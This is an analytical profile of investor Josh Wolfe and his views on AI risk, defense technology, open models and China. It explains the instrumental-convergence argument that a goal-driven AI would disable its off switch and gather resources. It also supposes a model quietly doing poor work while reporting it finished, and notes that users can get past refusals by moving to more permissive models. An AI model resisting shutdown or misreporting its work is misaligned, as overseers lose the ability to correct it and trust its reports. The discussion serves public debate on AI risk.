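# Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital on AI Risk, Defense Technology and Competition with China

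## 2000 to 2022: Lux Capital and its early bets on AI and defense

Josh Wolfe is an American venture capitalist who co-founded Lux Capital, a New York firm that invests in young science and technology companies. Lux was an early investor in the weapons maker Anduril and in Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Wolfe comments often on AI, war and relations with China. He rejects both the fear that AI will end humanity and the demand to build it at full speed.

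People listen to Wolfe because he helps decide which companies get money and because a few of his early bets made very large returns, though he does not design AI systems or study their safety. In July 2023 he also testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, at the session covered by the committee's *Commanding Heights* (2023). He told the members that Lux does not "put profit over principles", in remarks reprinted in Lux Capital's *Never Again*. That may be true, but he has a financial stake in much of what he recommends, and his arguments need checking with that in mind.

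In the debate over AI that Wolfe has joined, "existential risk" means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. Much of the money for work on AI risk comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. The movement's loudest opponents belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible.

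A separate dispute is over who gets to hold the technology. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The makers of closed models keep the parameters on their own servers and charge for access to the model.

Wolfe has discussed his views publicly for a quarter-century. The best source is his quarterly letter to Lux's institutional investors, which Lux publishes. Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* lists recent letters by date, alongside long interviews such as The Knowledge Project (March 2025) and Bloomberg's Odd Lots (September 2025). Transcripts of earlier conversations include Masters in Business' *Transcript* (2019) and a Stanford talk, STVP's *Investing at the Cutting Edge* (2024). Wolfe also posts on X about subjects well beyond technology. In *Conversations*,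 an interviewer for the newsletter Praying for Exits remarked on how consistently he tweets about old-school New York rap and niche films. The letters are fuller and more careful, but they are also sales documents, since their first readers are the people Wolfe will ask for money next time.

### A small fund with an early theory

Wolfe told Praying for Exits that his path to finance began in high school, when he was doing HIV research and noticed his scientific mentor making thousands of dollars in the markets while the experiments ran. He went on to study economics and finance at Cornell, with a stint on Prudential's municipal-bond desk, and also worked in capital markets at Merrill Lynch and in investment banking at Salomon Smith Barney.

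In 2000, as the dot-com boom was collapsing, Wolfe founded Lux with Peter Hébert and Robert Paull. Their first outside backer was Bill Conway, a co-founder of the private-equity firm Carlyle Group. Wolfe attributes much of Conway's backing to luck, including the mood Conway was in that morning. Lux sought $100 million for its first institutional fund and raised $92.1 million, a shortfall Wolfe still mentions in Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025).

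Venture capital had moved from personal computers in the 1970s to biotechnology in the 1980s and to media, telecoms and the internet in the 1990s, so Lux's founders guessed that the physical and material sciences would come next. "We were early and wrong", Wolfe writes in the same letter. He says Lux overrated how well a company could keep a technology to itself and underrated how much depended on the company's founders. The admission is relevant because Wolfe still reasons from historical waves when he forecasts where AI is going.

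Kurion went much better. Wolfe had noticed that the famous investors were all talking about solar, wind and biofuels, and nobody was talking about nuclear power. He asked what was wrong with it, decided it was the waste, found no startup working on the problem, and helped create one in 2008. Wolfe says the leading Silicon Valley firms, including Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, all turned it down. Kurion then worked on the cleanup after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. In 2016 the French company Veolia bought it for nearly $400 million, or 34 times Lux's total investment, according to Invest For Kids' *Josh Wolfe*. Wolfe concluded that he should look at industries that other investors avoid out of distaste, and he soon applied this lesson to weapons.

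The firm grew steadily after that. *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion Across Two New Funds* (Marinova, 2019) reported a $500 million fund for young companies and a $550 million fund for more mature ones. In January 2026 Lux announced its ninth fund, of $1.5 billion, and Lux Capital's *Josh Wolfe* gives the total under management as $7 billion. Lux has made more than 250 investments and helped found 39 of the companies. Aerospace and defense now account for about a third of its activity, according to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Lux Capital's $1.5B fund, the bifurcation of venture* (2026), a brief summary of an interview on a technology talk show.

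### Nvidia, 2016

The bet Wolfe cites most often as proof of his foresight was on Nvidia, which was already publicly traded. In 2016 most people knew Nvidia as a maker of graphics chips for video games. Intel, the industry giant, sold central processing units (CPUs), which have a handful of powerful cores and suit tasks that proceed step by step. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that perform the same calculation on many numbers at once. Games need this to draw millions of pixels, and neural networks need it because training them consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers.

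Lux saw the change at Zoox, a self-driving-car startup that it had invested in and that Amazon later bought. Zoox was moving its computing from CPUs to GPUs. Wolfe recalls watching its engineers play what looked like Grand Theft Auto with feeds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They were training cars in simulation, on Nvidia chips that were not yet on sale. Wolfe could see that Zoox's whole product depended on Nvidia's business outside games, which would have looked like only a promising sideline to an investor who read just Nvidia's accounts.

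He made the case in public at a charity investment conference in Chicago in October 2016. His advice was to buy Nvidia and to short Intel, that is, to borrow Intel shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Market Folly's *Josh Wolfe Short Intel, Long nVidia* (2016) has notes on the pitch. Intel was a shell of its former self, Wolfe argued, trying to buy success through acquisitions and unable to attract graduates of the top schools. Nvidia was the "arms dealer" to all the companies Lux was backing, with $850 million in free cash flow that year and $1 billion expected the next. (One of the acquisitions was Nervana Systems, an AI startup from Lux's own portfolio, which Intel had just bought.)

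Wolfe now says that Nvidia was worth $15 billion at the time and Intel $150 billion. By late 2025 Nvidia was worth $4.5 trillion, 300 times the figure he gives. That figure may be too low, since he gave it years later and Nvidia's shares climbed steeply during 2016, so $15 billion fits the beginning of that year better than the Chicago talk. But his recommendation is on record with a date, and Nvidia's gain since then has been enormous.

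Wolfe spotted a shift in demand for hardware because a private company let him watch it happen. He uses the episode in Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026) to support newer forecasts about chips and memory. It is at least relevant to those forecasts, though one success picked out afterward is weak evidence of how often such calls fail. It is hardly evidence at all on whether advanced AI is dangerous, because someone can correctly predict who will sell the chips and still be wrong about what people will build with them.

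### Anduril

Palmer Luckey started Anduril in 2017 with Brian Schimpf, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. Luckey had invented the Oculus virtual-reality headset, sold his company to Meta and then lost his job there, according to Semafor's *Anduril CEO*. Lux invested in Anduril's seed round, the first round of funding a startup raises from investors.

Anduril's early products were for surveillance. *Anduril & Defense Tech*, by Elad Gil, another investor in the company, describes networks of sensors, towers and drones connected by software. An operator could use these networks to guard a military base or a power plant, track a wildfire, or create what Gil calls a "virtual border". Anduril added weapons later. By May 2026 the Pentagon was turning to it for drones, missiles and software, according to Fortune's *Inside Anduril* (2026), and the company had also built an uncrewed submarine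 for Australia and flown an autonomous fighter jet. Anduril takes more commercial risk than a traditional contractor. It approved Arsenal-1, a factory in Ohio planned at roughly five million square feet, before it had the contracts to fill it.

In 2017 this was not a respectable thing to fund. Employees at large technology companies were protesting against military work, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after its staff objected. Venture firms also worried about their own investors. Lux's backers included foundations and university endowments, and many institutions avoided direct investment in defense on ethical grounds, a point Wolfe makes in TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on defense tech bubble risks, sail drone's pivot to gray* (2025), another summary of a broadcast interview. Wolfe also "battled his own firm's partners" to make the investment,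 according to a January 2023 profile by Margaux MacColl in The Information.

In 2019, news emerged that Anduril had developed the Interceptor, a self-piloted drone that destroys other drones. It did not target people, and a human operator had to approve each attack, but the approval step is a product setting that somebody can change. Fortune's *Term Sheet* (2019) quoted Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons. Kosmyna argued that Anduril had already opened "the so-called Pandora's box" and that such technologies are "very rarely used as intended". Cliffipedia's *Lux Capital* mentions other, unnamed critics who objected to the use of Anduril's equipment for surveillance along the border with Mexico and faulted Lux for funding it.

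Wolfe was growing more convinced that American forces were badly equipped. According to MacColl's profile, US soldiers took him on a two-week trip through five Asian countries in 2019 so that he could tell their generals where the technology was failing. In Thailand he watched troops storm mock criminal hideouts while struggling to get a signal on outdated radios. Back at the Pentagon, he told the commanders that an enemy mole there wouldn't steal anything, but would just make sure that nobody improved the systems, "because they're that bad". One of those commanders was General Tony Thomas, who then headed US Special Operations Command and is now a venture partner at Lux.

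Wolfe answers the moral objection in a Lux Capital essay, *A Serious Investment in a Serious Company*, which he wrote after Lux had put much more money into a later round. He argues that a strong defense deters attack and so reduces suffering. On who controls the weapons, he notes that Congress and the courts oversee the US military, and he recalls seeing lawyers forbid special-operations troops to take actions that would have made a mission succeed. He complains that leading technology companies had refused to help their own country's military, often while assisting foreign ones. He also says Lux invested partly to influence how and where people use the new weapons. Deena Shakir, then a new partner at Lux, similarly told Marinova in 2019 that investors are responsible for fostering ethical standards in a company's earliest days.

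Wolfe partly answers the critics, since legal oversight is a real check and a boycott by the most capable engineers would not have made weapons disappear. But Kosmyna worried about what happens to a weapon once it exists, and civilian control does not resolve that worry, because a lawful government can loosen its own rules and Anduril also sells to other governments. The argument from influence is weaker, because Wolfe offers no example in the essay of Lux changing what Anduril built or whom it sold to, and an early investor's share of a company normally shrinks as later investors put in billions.

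The essay reflects Wolfe's more general belief that the danger lies in human nature, which he regards as constant. Science and technology "have no agency or intentions", he told Praying for Exits. If he is right, what matters about a weapon is who holds it, and arming a democracy is reasonable. The claim that technology has no agency is easier to defend for a surveillance tower than for software that chooses its own steps toward a goal.

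The investment has done very well financially. In October 2026 Anduril offered to let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion in shares, at a price that values the company at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). That summer it had reportedly discussed raising money at a valuation of about $100 billion, in the range of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*). Its revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, so buyers are paying about 41 times a year's sales, mostly for orders that have yet to arrive. Skeptics point out that the US government and its allies are the only customers. Schimpf, the chief executive, replies that the Pentagon behaves like many separate buyers. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Wolfe considers a bubble in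 defense technology inevitable and blames institutions that avoid investing in the sector directly but put large sums into it through intermediary funds.

### The holdings behind the arguments

Eight of Lux's companies matter for what Wolfe later said about AI and war. The first three belong to what he calls the new defense-industrial layer:

- Anduril makes autonomous weapons and the software that directs them.
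- Hadrian machines precision parts that, in Wolfe's phrase, "the supply chain forgot how to make".
- Saildrone runs uncrewed vessels that keep watch over waters the Navy has too few ships to patrol.
- Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for anyone to download.
- Together rents out computing power for AI and works on matching each model to the right chip.
- Cognition sells Devin, an AI software engineer that writes and debugs code on its own.
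- Sakana, in Japan, develops small models that improve by recombination. Wolfe describes the stake as a hedge against the assumption that the most advanced AI will remain North American.
- Flourish, which started inside Lux and raised half a billion dollars at its founding, is trying to build AI that learns continuously and runs on something closer to the power budget of a brain.

Wolfe groups Flourish, Cognition, Hugging Face and Together as a single bet on edge AI, meaning AI that runs on a device such as a phone or drone rather than in a data center. Strict limits on open-weight models would directly hurt Hugging Face. Anduril, Hadrian and Saildrone all benefit when the US government spends more to stay ahead of China.

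## Late 2023: the OpenAI crisis and the case against both doom and acceleration

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors wrote that he "was not consistently candid" with them, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps* reported. Nearly all of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman had his job back. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in that movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, though an OpenAI spokesman quoted by The Daily Beast denied that any director was an effective altruist. In her resignation thread (hlntnr, 2023), Toner wrote that the decision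 was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Her account fits the reason the board gave on the first day, and her background does not prove a different motive.

Searches found no posts by Wolfe on X about the crisis between November 17 and 30. The best record of his thinking is *Techno-Pragmatism*, an episode of Lux Capital's podcast *Securities* in which he talks with the host, his colleague Danny Crichton. Wolfe mentions an interview that Elon Musk gave "just yesterday" at the DealBook conference, so they recorded the conversation on November 30. The episode came out the next day, according to its listing (Securities, 2023).

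Crichton described the firing as a clash between people afraid of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and people eager for it. Wolfe passed no judgment on the firing and did not blame effective altruism. He said that if he were on the board, he would worry that OpenAI was a closed system "growing in monopoly power".

He was fairly kind about effective altruism when it did come up, in June 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting* he complained that donors had wasted fortunes on climate causes because giving to them felt good. Effective altruists, he said, had been "rational in trying to determine where we can do the most good". They looked for unlikely events with enormous consequences, where a little money might go a long way. He called Sam Bankman-Fried the movement's "emblematic figure". (Bankman-Fried,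 a cryptocurrency billionaire, was its most famous donor until his exchange collapsed, and a jury convicted him of fraud two weeks before the OpenAI crisis.)

### Neither utopia nor apocalypse

Wolfe sets out the first part of his argument in Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2023 Report*, the quarterly letter that prompted the podcast. He treats apocalypse and utopia as opposite destinations and wants neither. He writes that people who fixate on apocalypse become resigned and hand power to strongmen, and that people who promise utopia are selling biodomes and flying cars. "We won't cure all disease nor live forever", he tells Lux's investors.

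His evidence is that the Segway, Google Glass and the metaverse needed enthusiastic promoters and fizzled, while Wi-Fi, GPS and the new weight-loss drugs spread because they worked. He also thought that higher interest rates would lead to more realism. Investors will fund a story about the distant future when money is nearly free, but with government debt paying 5 percent, a founder has to show that the technology works now. Crichton calls this position techno-pragmatism, while Wolfe mostly says "realism" or "pragmatism".

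This is a decent argument against expecting utopia, but not against expecting apocalypse. Wolfe complains that apocalyptic thinking makes people passive, but a belief can do that and still be true. The list of inventions doesn't support him either, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to add it. Most people who worry about existential risk also don't think catastrophe is certain. Someone who put the odds at one in a hundred could have signed the one-sentence statement that Altman and others signed in 2023, reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), which called for treating extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

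Wolfe partly concedes the point in the podcast. Musk had said that the genie's head was peeking out of the bottle, which Wolfe called a nice way to hedge "because nobody knows". If nobody knows, Wolfe needs a separate reason to think the danger is small.

### Whether machines want to dominate

He takes that reason from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. "I'm at the moment currently in the Yann LeCun camp", Wolfe says on Lux Capital's podcast. LeCun was publicly arguing with the physicist Max Tegmark and others whom Wolfe calls "peril prognosticators". In this view, people like to boss each other around and compete for money and status, but machines have no such drives and pursue whatever incentives their makers program into them.

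This fits Wolfe's general belief that the danger lies in human nature, and the AI risks he raises in his letters that winter come from people. In the third-quarter letter he worries about faked images, and in Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2023 Report* about "good AI being used by bad actors" to undermine elections.

Futurism quotes LeCun's argument that if intelligence brought a wish to dominate, the cleverest scientists, such as Einstein, would have been the ones seeking power, and they weren't. That is a good reply to the claim that a smart machine must be ambitious, but the best-known argument for AI risk, which researchers now call instrumental convergence, does not depend on ambition. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

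The argument starts with a capable system that has almost any goal, such as fetching coffee. Suppose it would succeed nine times in ten if left alone, but there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody switches it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 percent, so a system whose only goal is the coffee will disable it if it can, even with no fear of death or love of power. More money, computing power and access also help with nearly every goal, so the system has a motive to collect them too, and nobody has to program in either motive.

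LeCun debated this argument at length in 2019 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the source of the coffee example, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In a comment reproduced by Parlons Futur, LeCun answered that the problem arises only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine are foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In his view, designers would put the safeguards into the objective. He called this approach "objective-driven AI" in a 2023 interview with Wired, which TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* summarizes.

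In the coffee example, a large enough penalty for touching the switch does change the answer, so LeCun is right that the behavior isn't inevitable. But he has also granted that a capable machine needs the safeguards to prevent the bad outcome, so they have to be correct even in situations nobody thought of. Today's systems also don't have an objective that an engineer can directly edit. Developers reward a model for good answers over many training examples, then test it to find out what tendencies it picked up. Wolfe's claim that "We program them to decide what incentives they're seeking" is a poor description of that process.

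### Denial

Wolfe fears "denial, not domination" from machines. ChatGPT users have seen it decline requests, which he compares to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* refusing an astronaut's order. The danger grows in stages, as people hand a task over to a machine, the machine refuses to do what they ask, and they have no other machine to turn to.

He is somewhat inconsistent about how bad this would be. He says a dominant AI without competitors "would be a danger to humanity", but about a minute later he describes being locked out of one as a "Kafkaesque nuisance, not a global existential one". The first description seems more accurate if the AI runs a hospital or a power grid.

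His remedy is to let "a thousand other flowers bloom". If ChatGPT refuses a request, the user can try Anthropic's model, and if that refuses too, Grok, the model from Musk's company, which will probably agree. He also wants open models, and mentions Meta's Llama and Hugging Face, in which Lux holds a stake. This remedy would work for the refusals Wolfe had in mind. A business that depends on one AI supplier is in a weak position, and a second supplier fixes that. He later used the same idea to argue for American open models.

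But switching only works if the user knows about the refusal. Suppose a model quietly does a job badly instead of declining it, for example by writing a program that skips the hard cases and reporting that the work is finished.

That would be denial in Wolfe's sense, because the machine would not be doing what its user wanted. It would also be worse than anything he described, because a user who reads "Sorry, can't answer that" can try another model, while one who gets mediocre work will probably conclude that the task was hard. Competition would still help a little, since someone could give the same job to two models and compare the results, but they would have to suspect a problem and match the test carefully, and most customers just want their one job done.

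Crichton raised a further difficulty during the conversation. He had been reading a novel, *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, in which robots are frightening because they never rebel, whereas a dictator's soldiers may eventually refuse to fire. On that view, people should want machines that refuse some orders. Wolfe replied that he wanted systems that correct errors, the way a spell-checker flags a word, and not systems that refuse. His reply is hard to reconcile with the novel's example, because a robot that worked like a spell-checker would still obey a dictator who insisted.

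Some refusals protect people other than the user, and in a market full of alternatives, users can get around those as well as the annoying ones. Someone who wants help with a weapon can also go from ChatGPT to Anthropic to Grok. With a thousand models on offer, the most permissive one determines how much help that person can get, however strict the others are.

### Who does the restraining

Wolfe does want some kind of restraint. He writes in Lux Capital's letter that progress comes from "restraining inhibitory forces and controls we call criticism and error correction". In his view, knowledge grows when people make guesses and others criticize them, which science and investigative journalism do well and dictatorships do badly. He groups open AI models with science and journalism because researchers all over the world can inspect the models and fix their faults.

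Wolfe sees no role for government in regulating AI for now. "That should be self-regulation", he says in the podcast, citing search engines and software, which grew up without much regulation. He adds that by the time the Justice Department goes after a monopolist, a competitor is already ready to challenge it.

That last remark is a decent rough rule about market power, but it has little to do with safety. A new search engine can take customers from an old one, but it can't undo an accident. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the economic objection in a comment on a 2023 debate between LeCun and Tegmark's side. Safety from existential catastrophe is a common good, he wrote, "and so companies should be expected to undersupply it". A company that delays a product for another six months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit. Krueger also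 noted that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had acknowledged failing to act over its part in the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. There was plenty of outside criticism in that case, but it did not make the company act in time.

Wolfe likens criticism and error correction to a car's seatbelt and mirrors, which let a driver proceed "with intention". The comparison doesn't help his case, because although some carmakers offered seatbelts in the 1950s, not all American cars came with them until federal rules required them in 1968.

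Wolfe was recommending self-regulation in the same month that the AI industry's most ambitious attempt at it failed. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board over the company, with the power to fire the chief executive and no duty to make money for investors. When the board used that power, it had to reverse its decision within a week. The directors may have acted clumsily, and they certainly explained themselves badly. But self-regulation requires more than good intentions; someone inside the company must be able to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's employees and its largest investor, Microsoft, showed that nobody at OpenAI could. Wolfe does not discuss this in the podcast.

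Error correction also needs an error that people survive. Crichton pressed him on exactly that.

### The virus and the vaccine

Crichton posed a hypothetical in which someone with an open model could download the design for Ebola, print it at home and start an epidemic, and asked how anyone could prevent that without controlling the models.

Wolfe called this a "low probability, super high consequence event" and said that foundations, governments and startups would race to make a vaccine to counter the virus. He said the fastest vaccine before COVID-19, for Ebola, took about five years, while the COVID vaccine took weeks or arguably days, though mass distribution took longer. (The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, at about four years, is usually considered the previous record, but this doesn't undermine his point.) He was confident that for any threat people identify, "we will have a counter-solution".

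He is right about the design. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus around January 10, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on their vaccine's sequence by January 13. Everything after that was slow:

| Stage | Date | Time since the design |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16, 2020 | 9 weeks |
| US regulators authorize Moderna's vaccine | December 18, 2020 | 11 months |
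| Half the world's people have had at least one dose of some COVID vaccine | around early November 2021 | nearly 22 months |

The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Better AI would have prevented few of them by speeding up vaccine design, which took three days at most. Trials, manufacturing, cold storage and persuading people to get vaccinated took months. Wolfe makes the same point himself about new drugs later in the same podcast, saying that AI can speed up only the part that happens on a computer, because "we still have to go through clinical trials".

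COVID was also a fairly easy case, because it killed about one in a hundred of the people it infected, or fewer, and turned out to be a good target for a vaccine. Researchers have tried for four decades to develop an HIV vaccine without success. Someone engineering a virus could choose one that is hard to vaccinate against, or release several at once. Faster vaccines are still well worth having, and factories on standby could cut months from the times in the table above, but somebody has to pay for that preparation before the threat appears.

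Wolfe's second argument, that the precautionary principle has victims of its own, is better. Under that principle, society should hold back a possibly catastrophic technology until someone shows it to be safe. Slowing AI down would also slow work on cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Some of the patients who died in the meantime might have been researchers who would have made the next discovery, so the loss compounds.

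Wolfe's argument depends almost entirely on the size of the risk, which he calls "super low" without giving a number. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. As a rough comparison, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 8 million expected deaths. If precaution removed that risk but delayed a complete cure for cancer by a year, it would be the worse choice, and Wolfe would be right. At a risk of one in a hundred, the expected deaths rise to 80 million, and precaution would be worth a delay of up to eight years. These estimates assume that AI would deliver the cure. They also leave out everyone who would never be born, and including them would heavily favor precaution.

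He also argues as if the only choice were between full precaution and none. A rule requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences would hinder Crichton's home bioprinter but barely inconvenience an Alzheimer's lab. In 2025 he praised effective altruists for considering rare events with huge consequences, which is the kind of reasoning that leads people to propose such rules. Funding protection against a catastrophe is consistent with opposing a ban on the technology behind it. But in 2023 he treated the rarity of the event as a reason to leave the models alone, whereas effective altruists argue that rarity alone doesn't justify doing so.

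### Why he keeps his distance from e/acc

Wolfe was skeptical of effective accelerationism, although his views might seem to place him among its supporters. The movement's best-known champion is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who, as Axios puts it, wants to move faster "and with no limits". Crichton, who shared Wolfe's skepticism, asked him to explain it.

Much of his answer was sympathetic. He thought the movement was a reaction to too much gloom, in films as well as in politics, and to growing calls for regulation, "which we also agree with". He accepted its argument that China or Russia would get ahead if America held back. He said that superior weapons and the space race had helped bankrupt the Soviet Union, and that he wanted more of that.

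Wolfe said accelerationists' attitude to anyone in their way was "Run them over, shame them." He suspected that many people joined the movement to belong to a tribe and to look "backable" to venture capitalists. He also objected to its priorities, connecting it with Musk's plans to settle other planets when there was so much to do on this one, from curing heart disease to repairing trust in elections. He said the free spread of technology "is no panacea" because it ignores the human consequences.

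Those differences are real, and the last one matters because someone who expects technology to have bad effects on people will look for them, while a true accelerationist may not bother. But they are differences of temperament more than of policy, since Wolfe and the accelerationists agreed on whether governments should restrain the companies building AI. Crichton brought up *My techno-optimism*, an essay published that same week by Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Like Wolfe, Buterin disliked both camps and put his hopes in defenses such as vaccines. But he took the risk of losing control to a superintelligent AI seriously, which Wolfe did not, and he wanted people to deliberately favor defensive technologies over dangerous ones. Wolfe trusted that the defense would turn up once it was needed.

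## 2024 and 2025: open models, competition with China and crisis games

In 2023 Wolfe wanted many competing AI models so that no single one could lock people out. By March 2025 he expected so much competition that the models themselves would be poor assets. He argued this in an interview on the podcast The Knowledge Project. The show's notes mostly paraphrase him but quote a few lines, such as "The real value is going to be in the repository of data".

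### Cheap models, valuable data

Wolfe thinks AI models are becoming commodities, like wheat or copper. Buyers treat a commodity as the same whoever makes it, so its price falls toward the cost of producing it. He thinks private data keeps its value because nobody else can collect it, and his examples are Bloomberg's financial data, hospitals' medical records and drug companies' failed experiments. The failed experiments are the best example, since journals rarely publish failures and the public papers used to train models therefore contain few of them.

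He wrote that summer in Lux Capital's *Lux Q2 2025 Report* (2025) that open models "now perform nearly as well as their pricier cousins", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned gross margins of 50 to 70 percent on their closed ones. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.) Commodity sellers don't earn margins that high, so customers were clearly still paying extra for something. But the companies were using up the money to train their next models, and Wolfe suggested that investors might invest in both open and closed models.

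In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its main index and based 60 percent of the score on tests with private questions or answers. The best open model trailed the best closed one by 3 points on the old index and by 12 on the new one, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, though. According to Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the best models that people could download when the new index launched were China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each.

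The gap between open and closed models was wider on the new index. Models can learn the answers to public questions during training, and the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks. Open models seem to have looked interchangeable with closed ones partly because the old questions were easier to prepare for.

Wolfe's view holds up better for particular tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the tests in the index, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code. Cognition, one of Lux's companies, created the test. Yang also reported that DeepSeek's free model scored 28 percent on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent. For some tasks, customers can already choose a model based on price, even if the best closed models are well ahead overall.

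Wolfe also predicted that 30 to 50 percent of inference would move from data centers to phones and other devices. He first raised this as a "what if" in late 2024, in Lux Capital's *The Titanic Lessons of VC with Josh Wolfe*. Apple had published research on running small models from a phone's memory, and it was the one technology giant that wasn't spending billions on data centers. A phone could handle private material such as emails and health data and send other questions to the cloud. Companies would then have built too many data centers, as telecom companies built too much fiber-optic cable around 2000, and the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung would gain. By March, the show's notes presented the idea as a plain prediction, but now described Samsung as following Intel into decline.

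The forecast is hard to check unless it is clear whether to count requests or computing. If phones answer 50 short questions and a data center carries out 50 long tasks that each take a thousand times as much computing, half of the requests have moved to devices, but only 0.1 percent of the computing has. The share of requests matters for privacy, but the share of computing determines whether data centers would be left empty.

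### Llama, and what Meta did next

Wolfe thought Meta understood all this better than its rivals. The notes call its release of Llama "the smartest play", because outsiders would improve the model for free and Meta would still have the data from WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. But even then, Meta couldn't read personal WhatsApp messages because they were encrypted.

Meta released Llama 4 a month after the interview. The release went badly, and the reasons were still a topic when Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, spoke to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. By the summer of 2025, Wolfe was telling his investors that Meta had "starkly changed its course". It was building proprietary models and hiring a new superintelligence team, reportedly with offers of up to $1 billion for one scientist. Offers that large suggest Meta did not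 believe models were becoming interchangeable.

Meta partly returned to open release in 2026. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay warning against control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger model, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two linked Mac desktops. Many developers can use it for free, but the license limits commercial use. Hugging Face and Together, both in Lux's portfolio, are among the distributors.

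Even in the title of its announcement, Meta claimed only an American record. Twelve days later, Artificial Analysis ranked Chinese models first among open models, whether or not it counted Kimi. So Wolfe was right that open release would remain useful to Meta, but wrong to expect the data to be enough, because Meta had the data the whole time and still fell behind. Bosworth says a top model is "super important" but that "having that alone doesn't mean you win".

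### Hiring the leaders without buying the company

The race for talent produced a kind of deal that Wolfe hates, which he calls "license and acqui-hire" in his letter. A large company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. The deal may therefore avoid a merger review, and ordinary employees may get nothing for their shares. Wolfe traces the practice from Microsoft's deal with Inflection through Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI to Meta's with Scale AI, and blames American antitrust officials for making normal acquisitions so difficult.

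He repeated the complaint on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in September 2025. Bloomberg's episode description, *Josh Wolfe on AI and the Breaking of Silicon Valley's Social Contract*, mentions workers left "in the lurch" and venture capitalists left holding the bag. Under that social contract, people accept lower pay and a high chance of failure at a startup because everyone shares in the money if it succeeds. The description also says he thought Nvidia might have run its course, nine years after he recommended it.

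The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, similarly argues that without the hope of a big payout, talented people will choose safer jobs at the dominant firms, and fewer of them will have the money to start companies later. Wolfe, as an investor, has an interest in this too, but investors don't always lose. Semafor's *Employment woes are coming for startup talent* (2025) reports that when Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hire its chief executive, it also cashed out some of the venture backers. Cognition then took on the rest of the Windsurf team. Wolfe praises this as "a masterful move" in the same letter in which he calls deals like Google's a serious threat to the innovation economy.

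Wolfe expects investors to write protections against "talent raids" and "orphaned equity" into their contracts. That could help if the contracts also cover employees. The investor Yohei Nakajima took some comfort from the anger over the Windsurf deal and hoped it would lead to clearer standards (Garfinkle, 2025, *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees*).

### Office work and manual trades

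Wolfe expects AI to hurt office workers more than plumbers. He told The Knowledge Project that AI could already diagnose patients better than many doctors and read legal documents precisely, but that no robot could properly serve a meal or fold laundry. A plumber knows which pipe to tap, and nobody has written that knowledge down for a machine to learn. Wolfe also thinks human company will become more valuable as machine intelligence gets cheap, which would benefit nurses.

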